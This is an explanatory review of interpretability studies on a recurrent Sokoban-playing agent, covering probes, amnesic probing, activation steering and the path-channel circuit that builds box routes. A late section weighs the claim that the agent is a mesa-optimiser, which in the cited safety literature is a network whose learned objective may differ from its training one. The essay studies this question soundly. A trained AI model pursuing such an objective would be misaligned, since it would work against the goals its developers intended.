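The study measured how well AI systems can rediscover known results, so it is not independent confirmation. It took its set-up from the original paper and supplied an agent that was already trained, rather than replicating the finding in a new one. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and a language model graded the reports, although a blinded expert largely agreed with its grades. The original paper may also have been in the AI agents' training data, but the weak results of the other systems, which ran on the same language models,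 make simple recall less likely.

According to the study's examination of their records, those other systems chose unsuitable probe targets early on, which held back their later work on plan formation and interventions. Bush and colleagues could have run into the same problem. If they had trained probes only to predict the agent's action several steps ahead, they would have found almost nothing beyond what the raw board provides, and might have concluded that the DRC has no plan.

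## Does the agent act on the plans that probes read?

A map that predicts the agent's moves may play no part in producing them. The DRC's critic, for example, could use a forecast of the remaining route to estimate future reward, while the actor chooses its moves from other features. To find out whether the agent uses the map, researchers have to change the map and see whether the agent's moves change.

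### Readable but unused

Networks can store information they don't need for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe on one of these networks could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe on a network trained on the same number of unfiltered pairs reached 82.9%.

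Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on a different task. When networks of the same type started from random word vectors and trained on the full data set, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The DRC starts from random weights, so it can't inherit information this way. But Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks that learn their word vectors from scratch still encode properties their task doesn't require.

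A more direct way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see whether performance suffers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe to read a property, deleted from the activations every direction that the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe could do noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

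| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently relies on parts of speech at this point. It doesn't rely on the starts of phrases, although a probe can read them well. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random hurt word prediction nearly as much. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect on word prediction.

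The result for phrases applies only to BERT's last layer, in a test where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing it from the middle layers had a larger effect. So a layer may not use information that an earlier layer has used.

### Adding, removing and swapping

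Removing information tests whether a network needs it, but the result can overstate or understate that need. The deleted directions may also carry other information, so the network may get worse for an unrelated reason. Alternatively, the network may rebuild what it lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's early layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers could read them again with only moderately lower accuracy. A DRC would have a better chance of rebuilding what was removed, because it sees the board again at every tick. Removing a planned route once might therefore have no effect even if the agent depends on it. The procedure also deletes only what a linear probe can find.

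Adding a direction tests whether a representation is enough to change behaviour. The experimenter takes the weights $w_k$ with which a probe recognises answer *k* and adds them to the activations *g*. The probe's score for that answer then rises by the squared length of the weight vector:

$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = l_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2.$$

For example, adding $w_k = (3, 4)$ to $g = (1, 0)$ gives (4, 4) and raises the score from 3 to 28. The probe will almost certainly give answer *k*, but the network may never have produced activations like (4, 4) during training and could respond to them in ways unrelated to the answer. The DRC also squashes each number in its memory to between −1 and 1 before passing it on, so a large addition can push it to the limit and erase the distinctions it carried. Repeated additions can also build up because the memory persists. If the network keeps half of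 the old value at each tick, adding the same vector at every tick builds towards twice that vector.

Swapping replaces activations with ones from another input. Suppose the agent pushes a box up at the end of a corridor on one board and down on another. An experimenter could copy the activations at the corridor's end from the first run into the second and see whether the box now goes up. The network really produces the copied values, so they are safer than an added vector. But they may contradict the activations on neighbouring squares, and that combination may never occur in normal play. A swap also copies everything stored at the corridor's end, including the description of nearby walls, so a change in behaviour would not show which part caused it.

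With any of these methods, a failed intervention is weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the information. Probes can read a version of the map from each of the DRC's three layers, so changing one version may have little effect if the others still contain the old route.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues chose to add directions. For a square at position (*x*, *y*), they added the probe's weights for the desired answer to the 32 numbers in the DRC's memory at that square:

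$$g'_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers designed two kinds of levels, each with a short and a long route to a solution. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the player can walk there by either of two paths. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the player can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes. The researchers drew 25 levels of each kind and rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each, giving 200 levels of each kind.

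The intervention had two parts. The short-route part added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route at every step of the episode. The directional part added one arrow to start the agent on the long route. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the arrow marked the agent's step onto the first square of the long route. In Box-Shortcut levels, it marked the push that would start the box on its long route. The directional part ended once the agent had taken that step or made that push. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

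As a control, they repeated everything with vectors from untrained, randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. They used five trained and five random probes, and changed one layer at a time. The table gives the average success rates:

| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
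| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did much better than the random ones, but random vectors still diverted the agent in about 30% of Agent-Shortcut levels. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations between 33 and 38 points. In layer 3, where the average was 27.8%, a spread this large means that at least one of the five random probes must have worked in more than 60% of the levels. Disturbing the squares along a path seems to be enough in some cases to make the agent avoid it. The best evidence in the table is therefore for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked and trained ones worked four times out of five.

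When Bush and colleagues read the map again four steps into some of these episodes, it showed the long way. The arrow they had added covered only the first square, so the network must have filled in the rest. However, the agent may already have been on the long path by then, and a forecast based only on its new position would look the same.

#### Strength and the closed path

In further tests, the researchers multiplied the vectors by a strength α before adding them, and put arrows on up to three squares of the long way. Success fell when α was too low or too high. Extra arrows raised success at low strengths and lowered it at high ones. We would expect this if weak vectors leave the map mostly unchanged and strong ones push the activations out of their normal range. The success rate at a single strength is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent depends on its map.

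Without the short-route part, the arrows were less successful in both kinds of levels, but the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for box routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans its own path mainly by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies more on the arrows when planning box routes.

The agent may take the other path only because adding the "never" vector along the short path makes it look walled up. The agent can never step onto a wall, so every wall square has the label "never", and the vector may partly mean "wall". If it does, any agent that can find its way round obstacles would avoid the short path. The success rates of over 90% would then show that the agent uses its description of the present board, which is also consistent with the easier-features explanation. One could test this by training a probe to tell walls from free squares that the agent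 won't visit, and removing the wall direction from the "never" vector before adding it.

This objection applies less to the box results. More of the effect there came from the arrows, and an arrow that marks a push to the right can't be mistaken for a wall.

#### Steering on ordinary levels

The shortcut levels are simple and handmade. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports steering tests on the hard Boxoban levels, using a separately trained DRC(3,3) and a more careful way of adding the vector. Instead of adding a fixed amount, the researchers added just enough to raise the probe's score to a chosen value α:

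$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h),$$

where *h* is the list of activations and *p* the probe's weights for the desired direction. In the small example above, a target of 10 would change the activations from (1, 0) to (1.84, 1.12) instead of (4, 4). They also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

They measured how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended:

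| Property changed | Probe's F1 score | Average effect | Effect in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The researchers introduced the best case because the box vectors seemed to work only when the new direction didn't obviously get the box stuck. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without obviously getting the box stuck.

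The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but changing what it reads hardly ever changes which box the agent moves. The network may work out the order of the boxes from the routes, so that its choice of move doesn't depend on a separate record of the next box. Or contradictory information elsewhere may override the single edit. The low steering score doesn't show which explanation is right.

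Intervening on the agent's direction in hard levels had an effect of only 7.1%, while Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent in over 90% of their levels. Several differences between the experiments could explain this gap. The tests on hard levels intervened only at the square where the agent was standing and did not mark another path as "never", which had mattered most for the agent's path in the shortcut levels. They also used the direction in which the agent leaves a square, which small probes on the other DRC had read less well than the direction from which it enters. Many of the alternative moves in a hard level would also be bad.

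The two sets of results agree better for boxes. Changing a box's planned direction often changes where the box goes, in two networks and in both simple and difficult levels. This is the strongest evidence that the agent acts on at least part of its map.

### Does the vector only push the agent at the fork?

In the shortcut experiments, the researchers added the arrow again at every step until the agent had followed it, so it was still there when the player reached the fork, or stood behind the box, and had to choose a direction. Suppose the activations at a square affect the agent only when it is about to enter that square. The arrow could then send the agent the long way by changing its move at that point, even if nothing the agent had stored about later moves influenced an earlier one.

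This objection still applies when the agent solves the rest of the level, because an agent that chose each move afresh could also finish by the long path. Once the player is some way along that path, continuing may be quicker than going back, and the "never" vectors still cover the short path.

A better test is to change the agent's representation of a later move and see whether an earlier, different move changes. Bush and colleagues ran such a test in what they call Cutoff levels. These resemble the corridor levels described earlier, where pushing the near box onto the target at the entrance shuts the agent out of the corridor, so the agent has to push that box aside instead.

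There were again 200 levels, made from 25 designs with corridors of various lengths. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps, and the vast majority when it had enough of them. The researchers wanted to see whether a change to the map could replace the extra thinking. They tried three interventions:

- **Agent-Only** added an arrow to the entrance square for the agent's step into the corridor.
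- **Box-Only** added an arrow to the near box's square for pushing the box out of the way.
- **Agent-and-Box** added both.

They added the arrows at every tick until the agent moved the near box. After that, the agent had to solve the level without help. They used no "never" vectors, so the problem with walls does not arise.

Box-Only is open to the same objection as before, because its arrow marks the push that the agent is about to make. Agent-Only is more informative, because its arrow marks a later step. Suppose the corridor runs upwards from the entrance, with the near box directly below the entrance and the player below the box. The added arrow means that the player will later enter the corridor by moving up. If adding this arrow only made the player move up, the player would push the box onto the entrance target and lose the level. To succeed, the agent has to walk round the box and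 push it sideways, which the arrow does not mark. The representation of a later step would therefore have to change what the agent does with the box now.

The Agent-Only intervention worked, but not in every layer. Bush and colleagues report that it was highly successful in layer 2, where Box-Only did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, Box-Only did much better than Agent-Only. They conclude that the network detects conflicts between its planned steps and its planned pushes in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and that layer 3 then updates the box routes. On this account, an agent arrow added in layer 3 comes too late to affect the box, and the network overwrites a box arrow added in layer 2.

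This account fits the order in which the layers run, but the researchers inferred it from the success rates and did not trace the computation. The failure of Box-Only in layer 2 is another reason for caution about probes. Single-square probes read box pushes best in layer 2, yet their vectors had no useful effect there in Cutoff levels. The vectors did have a useful effect there in Box-Shortcut levels, where the "never" vectors may have helped, so the agent doesn't simply ignore the box routes in layer 2.

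The Agent-Only result has two other possible explanations. First, any disturbance that delayed the agent's first push would give it extra ticks, which are all it needs to solve most of these levels. The random vectors partly control for this, but the trained ones might cause more delay. Counting the steps before the first push would show whether they do. Second, any sign of a future visit to the entrance square may make the agent keep that square clear, whichever way the arrow points. Adding an arrow for entering the square from the wrong side would show whether the agent uses the route itself or only the fact that it will need the square.

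Even in the second case, the agent would be using information about a later step to choose an earlier one. This is close to what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning, in which the representation of a later output causes the model to prepare for it. A successor-like forecast that the agent stored but never used would not have this effect.

### Following a route without comparing routes

The steering results are strong evidence that the DRC's map is more than a by-product, because the agent's choices depend on what the map contains. This dependence is clearest for box routes, and in Cutoff levels a mark for a later step can change an earlier push. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate possible actions by their predicted consequences, and the experiments provide much less evidence about whether the DRC does this.

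In the shortcut levels, the agent followed a longer route than the one it would have taken by itself. It may have used the route encoded in its hidden state without comparing it with any other. If it did compare routes before acting, we might expect it to reject the longer one, but the "never" vectors may have hidden the shorter route from any comparison the network makes.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped steering it towards a poor one. When two options were equally good, they could lock it into either. We would expect both findings if the agent compares plans. But the DRC sees the board again at every tick, so its usual computation could produce the better route once the steering stops, without representing both routes and finding that one has a higher value.

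The deadlocks are similarly ambiguous. If the agent does not push a box to a square where the box would get stuck, it may have predicted the outcome of the push, or it may have a learned feature that marks certain squares as bad for boxes and overrides the arrow without any lookahead. The researchers suspect a third cause, that changing a single square leaves contradictory information on the others and the network malfunctions.

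A level with three routes of different lengths would allow a stricter test. If closing the shortest route in the hidden state always led the agent to take the second shortest, its choice would at least depend on the lengths of the remaining routes. But a process that extends all routes at once and keeps the first to connect would make the same choice without comparing them. To tell whether the agent compares routes, one has to know how the weights turn one version of the map into the next. Taufeeque and colleagues set out to learn this from the network's path channels.

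## How do the agent's weights build and revise a plan?

Researchers can decode the plan with probes and change it by steering, but neither method shows how the network computes it. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights in a 2025 paper first titled *Interpreting learned search*. Their network is a DRC(3,3) trained for two billion steps, the same one that paces before pushes it can't undo. Its weights are the same on every level, so an explanation of what they do should also hold for untested levels.

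### Path channels

The network's hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every one, guessed its purpose and then tested the guess. They call the channels that hold the planned routes *path channels*. A box-right channel, for instance, has strong activations on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. (Some channels use strong negative values for this instead.) The researchers sorted the channels into seven groups:

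| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, on every square | 4 |
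| Entity | Targets, and in some channels also boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, leaving 37 others.

To check the labels, the researchers used linear regression to reconstruct each channel's activations, first from the current board alone and then with the agent's future moves added. Adding the future moves raised the average correlation between reconstructed and actual activations from 0.21 to 0.66 for the box-movement channels. For the entity channels, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.77, as expected if they describe the current board. The correlation for the unlabelled channels rose from 0.16 to 0.40, so they probably contain information about future moves too.

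The map that Bush and colleagues read with their probes can represent only the next push for each square. The network can store more, because it has separate short-term and long-term path channels. The short-term box channels accurately predict pushes over the next 10 steps, while the long-term ones cover roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead.

Suppose the agent has to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The short-term channels hold "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". While "right" is active, it keeps "down" out of the short-term channels. After the first push, the new picture of the board erases "right", and "down" moves from the long-term channel into the short-term ones. The channels therefore hold a queue of moves, which isn't needed to describe the present board.

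#### Clearing the memory

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested which channels the agent relies on to carry information from step to step. They replaced the contents of a group of channels with what the network computes if it starts from an empty memory and sees only the previous board. The channels then contained one step's worth of computation and nothing older. On medium levels, the solve rate fell as follows:

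| Channels cleared | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The second row controls for the number of channels. Clearing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the 37 others, so most of the memory that matters is in the path channels. The test doesn't show what that memory contains, because clearing the channels would erase any description of the board that takes more than one step to compute. We have to look at how the network fills these channels to find out.

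### Building a route on a small board

Take a room with four columns and four rows, surrounded by walls:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **2** | player | box | floor | floor |
| **3** | floor | floor | wall | floor |
| **4** | floor | floor | wall | target |

The box has to go right to D2 and then down to D4, because if it goes down first, the walls in column C block its way to the target.

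The weights that process the picture start the routes. For each box, they mark squares in each direction it could move, and for each target, they mark squares from which a push would lead towards it. So B2 gets both "right" and "down", and D3 gets "down", because a push down from D3 would put the box on the target.

*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these segments. A box that moves right from B2 arrives at C2, so "right" on B2 adds "right" on C2. Another kernel works backwards. The box must reach D3, perhaps from D2, before it can be pushed down from there, so "down" on D3 adds "down" on D2. Turn kernels connect different directions. The box can reach D2 by a push to the right from C2, so "down" on D2 adds "right" on C2. The part that grew from the box now meets the part that grew from the target. The turn kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a route usually turns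 only where it can't continue straight.

Negative contributions to the path channels at walls, targets and squares next to boxes stop a route by cancelling what the extension kernels add there. Without these contributions, the kernels could extend the route through a wall or past the target.

Meanwhile "down" has spread from B2 to B3 and B4, where it runs into the wall below. The down channel becomes negative at the wall. The extension kernels carry negative values along a route just as they carry positive ones, so the network backtracks by weakening the marks on B4, B3 and B2 one after another.

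On B2, "right" also competes with "down". The weights between short-term channels for different directions are mostly negative, so each direction suppresses the others on the same square and the strongest one wins. "Down" is already losing strength, so "right" takes over. Leaving out marks that lie off both routes, the channels develop like this:

| | Squares marked "right" | Squares marked "down" |
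|---|---|---|
| Start | B2 | B2, D3 |
| After extension | B2, C2 | B2, B3, B4, D2, D3 |
| After pruning and competition | B2, C2 | D2, D3 |

In the real network these stages overlap, because all the kernels run at every tick.

The agent still has to turn the box route into a move. To push a box right from B2, the player has to stand on A2, so other kernels copy the box route into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square. These channels have their own extension kernels, which add the walks between pushes, such as the one from C2 round to D1. This confirms Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the network works out the box routes first and adds the walking afterwards. The grid-next-action channels then pick out the move at the player's square, the pooled-next-action channels spread it over the whole board, and the last layers convert it into an action. After the move, the new positions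 of player and box cancel the marks for the step just taken.

#### Tests of the algorithm

The patterns in the kernels are clearest after averaging. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted individual kernels between box-down channels, many had the expected shape but most did not, so it is important that they also tested parts of the algorithm by changing them.

In a 20 × 20 level used to study backtracking, the route growing back from the target runs into a wall, retreats and finds another way. Changing the negative values at that wall to positive ones made the network draw its route straight through.

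They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a mark lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square turned negative. When they made the negative value positive, the mark kept its strength in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers note that negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as the competition between directions, and that their sample didn't filter these out. So the account of backtracking is well supported for distant parts of the plan, but less well supported for the next few moves.

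Researchers tested the competition between routes on a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right. Both routes appeared in the hidden state at first, and within a few steps one had suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the box-right and box-down channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

This also changes a conclusion from the same group's earlier work, in which they never found two complete plans represented at once. The network can evidently hold two complete routes for one box, at least when they are equally good. Nothing in the circuit suggests that it ever compares two complete plans for all four boxes.

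### Channels steer better than probes

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations of labelled channels on 10,000 transitions to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They counted a success if they could bring about any of the alternatives, which is how they had scored their probes in the best case. Changing the next-action channels worked 98.9% to 99.7% of the time. For the movement channels, they compared the results with those of the probes:

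| Direction changed | Using channels | Using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The advantage for boxes is small and within the margins of error. It is much larger for the agent's own movement, even though the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the results include steps when it was.

They conclude that probes also pick up spurious correlates. Training encourages a probe to use any activation that helps it predict the label, even if the network doesn't use that activation for the same purpose. For example, boxes tend to move towards targets, so a probe for "right" might give some weight to a channel that marks targets. Adding the probe's weights to the hidden state would then also disturb the network's record of where the targets are. Editing a box-right channel instead avoids this.

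The steering results for the agent's direction in the earlier experiments were therefore weak at least partly because of the probes, and they are poor evidence that the agent ignores its planned path.

### Making plans reach further

If the weights build routes by passing activation from square to square, we should be able to predict where this fails. The original network solves the backtracking level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the path channels on the larger boards, they saw that the network failed because the activations faded with distance and the route could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where it never needed longer routes.

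A simplified calculation shows how much a small change in the weights could matter. Suppose each extension passes on 80% of the activation from the previous square. After 20 squares, only about 1% of it is left:

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.01.$$

Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share to 96%, so 44% of the activation remains after the same distance. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activations grow until the network's squashing functions limit them, and a wrong route may never fade.

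The real network behaved similarly. When the researchers multiplied the weights that carry the hidden states between layers and ticks by 1.2, the agent solved the backtracking level at sizes up to 40 × 40. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, whereas before it had failed on any larger than 15 × 15. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4 on the 40 × 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

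The network's last layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so on larger ones the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next action from the hidden state. They used the probe both with and without the stronger weights, so it can't explain the improvement. The result is impressive because it came from diagnosing what had gone wrong. However, strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than strengthening all the weights between hidden states. If those kernels alone extended routes, one would expect strengthening them to work just as well.

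### Other training runs

Because labelling 96 channels by hand is laborious, Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic method for four more DRC(3,3) networks with different random seeds. The method labels channels by how well they predict future moves. On the original network, its labels for box and agent channels agreed only moderately with the hand-made ones (F1 score of 73.7%).

It found between 28 and 36 box and agent channels in the new networks, compared with 38 in the original. All five networks had both short-term and long-term channels, as well as kernels that extend routes in both directions. Most also had the competition between directions. The algorithm therefore recurs across training runs, though all five networks have the same architecture and play the same game.

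The researchers also followed the competition through the training of the original network. They compared the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves ("self") with the average weight to other directions ("cross"):

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}.$$

This measure rose from about −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. But it equals 1 as soon as the first weight is positive and the second negative, however small they are, and both weights kept growing long afterwards. If the DRC of Chung and colleagues developed at a similar pace, it had begun to form this mechanism by the end of its 25 million training steps, but the mechanism was probably still much weaker.

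### Are the path channels a map of action values?

The path channels might instead hold *action values*. An action value is the return an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. A network trained to maximise returns could easily learn to store how good it would be to push a box in each direction from each square. These values would predict the agent's pushes, but they would be a learned assessment of the situation, not a plan.

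The activations in path channels resemble a value function, an analogy that Taufeeque and colleagues also draw. Each square and direction has a separate activation, and the strongest one at a square determines the direction. Reaching a target strengthens a route and an obstacle weakens it, and both effects spread from square to square.

Unlike action values, the activations don't depend on the length of a route, and this is the most telling difference between them. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so a route with six extra pushes should be worth at least 0.6 points less before discounting. The researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn in its hidden state. The network chose the longer route, because its last part reached the target with a stronger activation. When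 the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. So it seems to choose the route that connects first. In normal play this is usually the shorter one, because routes grow one square at a time. A hidden state with two partly drawn routes is artificial, and this was only one level, but an action value should have favoured the shorter route in both cases.

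Values also spread only backwards, from outcomes to the actions that lead to them, whereas the extension kernels carry activation forwards as well. The value of a push depends on the whole board, including how the push affects the other boxes, but the network mostly computes a route for each box separately. There is also no reason for an action value to move from one channel to another once an earlier push is done.

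The path channels are therefore not action values in the usual sense, though their strengths serve some of the same purposes. Even if they were action values, the network could still be planning, because it would have to compute them anew for each level, as value iteration does. The critic may depend on the plan, because the researchers think the network probably estimates a position's value by counting the active squares in the path channels.

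### The claim that the agent contains a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the DRC is a *mesa-optimiser*. The term comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for good weights. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is also an optimiser. The concept matters for AI safety because such a network could pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on.

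Behaviour alone can't establish that a system is an optimiser, since the definition concerns its internal algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for a way to do it. FAR AI, the research organisation behind the path-channels paper, had already called the DRC a mesa-optimiser in 2024, mainly because it benefits from extra thinking time. A reader asked what evidence there was that the network used this time to search and not just to extract more complex features from the board.

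The circuit is much better evidence on this question than the behaviour was. The claim now rests on three components that Taufeeque and colleagues identified in the network: path channels that represent plans, extension kernels that encode how a push changes a box's position, and activation strengths that determine which route the network keeps. They also argue that the network's objective differs slightly but harmlessly from its training reward, because the activation strengths ignore the penalty for each step.

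The network fits the search part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition fairly well, since it extends several route segments, drops those that fail and keeps one that succeeds. The explicit objective is harder to find, because no part of the network appears to score finished routes. Many kernels determine a route's strength by raising or lowering activations along it, and the selected route is roughly the first to connect a box to a target. One could call this an objective, but it is spread over the same weights that build the routes.

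In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the agent a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but say they found only "sort of a value function". The abstract of the conference paper is more cautious. It describes a "planning-like algorithm" and "part of a learned transition model", and mentions neither a value function nor mesa-optimisers.

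A simpler network from the same line of research shows how little the label can mean. It learned from solved examples to draw the path between two points in a maze. According to FAR AI's *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, it seems to spread positive values from the two endpoints and negative ones from the dead ends until only the path remains positive. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer", but adds that the range of goals it can pursue is too limited to tell us much about more capable ones. The DRC does more, since it has to deal with pushes, several boxes and its own actions, but it also searches for little besides ways of getting boxes onto targets. Whether it deserves the label depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented", but that doesn't affect whether it stores plans.

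### Why a circuit is better evidence than a probe

A probe can score well whether the hidden state stores a plan or only features that are easier to learn from. The two explanations differ on where the information about future moves comes from and what the network does with it, and the circuit shows both. If the hidden state only described the board in a convenient form, the kernels should detect arrangements of walls, boxes and targets. Some do, and they feed the entity channels. But the kernels between path channels encode what happens to a box when the agent pushes it, connect one push to the next, and undo a route that hits a wall. Other weights connect the finished route to the agent's next action, a connection that would be missing if the agent stored a forecast without using it.

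The evidence strongly suggests that this network forms a plan, but not by scoring complete solutions. The network comes closest to Bush and colleagues' definition of planning when it handles individual boxes, where it predicts the effect of each push and abandons routes that don't work.

This still doesn't prove that the plan helped Chung and colleagues' predictor. Their DRC had far less training, and its hidden states also contained ordinary features. One could test this by giving the predictor only the path channels and then only the other channels.

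The account of the circuit also has large gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, apparently to save steps. They also don't know why routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every open direction. Routes grow this way only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change which plan the network chooses, and the researchers can't see why.

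The 21 unlabelled channels may be part of the answer. The researchers describe them in an appendix as not very useful, but write in the main text that they are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. They call these channels heuristics and believe that they influence the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels. If so, the unlabelled channels could contain much of what makes the agent good at Sokoban, including learned rules about which pushes to avoid. The network would then form real plans, but features of the board that are easier to learn from would help determine which plans it forms.

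## Do other agents and games show the same?

The evidence for stored plans has so far come from DRC(3,3) networks that play Sokoban. These networks have a memory and run their layers three times per move, which may make them unusually good at building routes. The IMPALA agent in the original comparison has neither, yet its hidden states also helped a predictor. If agents like IMPALA store routes too, IMPALA's gain is a poor measure of how much ordinary features help a predictor without a plan.

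### Fewer and more ticks

Bush and colleagues repeated their analysis on two other DRCs, each trained for 100 million transitions. DRC(1,9) has one layer that runs nine times per move, while DRC(9,1) has nine layers that run once, which makes it an ordinary recurrent network. Both do nine layers of computation per move, as DRC(3,3) does, so the comparison tests the effect of rearranging the sequential computation but not of reducing it.

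| | Unseen levels solved | Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps | Layers where single-square probes work well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 84.9% | 0.8% | Its only layer |
| DRC(9,1) | 94.2% | 5.3% | 6 to 8 for box pushes, 8 and 9 for the agent's steps |

In both networks, the decoded map became more accurate during the thinking steps. Adding the probes' vectors also steered both agents in the shortcut levels. In DRC(1,9), steering worked very well for the agent's path and somewhat less well for box routes. In DRC(9,1), the researchers had to multiply the vectors by four. Box routes in that network were much easier to change in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes decoded them slightly better in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network revises its box routes only in layer 6 and that the later layers just represent the result.

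The DRC(9,1) results suggest that an agent can develop a map and act on it without extra ticks. If Bush and colleagues tested DRC(1,9) on 1,000 medium levels, as they did their main agent, it solved only about eight more levels with extra time, which could easily be chance. An agent can apparently have a map that steers its behaviour and still barely pass the test that first suggested the DRC was planning. However, Bush and colleagues trained only one network of each kind.

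### A feed-forward agent in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues also used the IMPALA algorithm to train a feed-forward agent, a ResNet with 24 residual blocks, for 250 million transitions. Each block applies two convolutions and adds the result to the block's input. The agent has no memory, so it has to work out any plan again before every move.

Thinking steps can't help a ResNet agent, because standing still leaves the board unchanged and the network repeats the same computation. Improvement from thinking steps is the clearest behavioural sign of planning in the DRC, so a ResNet can't show this sign even if it plans. The same is true of IMPALA, which is another reason not to rely on the "non-planning" label.

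Single-square probes could also read a map from the ResNet. Their scores rose until about the tenth block for box pushes and about the sixteenth for the agent's steps. This fits the order found in the DRC, which works out the box routes first and then adds the agent's steps. After these peaks the scores fell, perhaps because the last blocks need only the next move and discard the rest of the route.

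The researchers drew the decoded box routes block by block for four levels. In two of them, the map contained a successful plan by the tenth block. In one of these two, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed one of them going to a target further away. These examples resemble the DRC's route-building, but four levels are too few to show how often this happens.

Steering also worked, again with vectors four times their normal size. It was very successful in both kinds of shortcut levels when the researchers changed the output of the first block, even though the probes decoded the map more accurately from later blocks. The researchers suggest that the network forms an initial plan in the first block and refines it afterwards.

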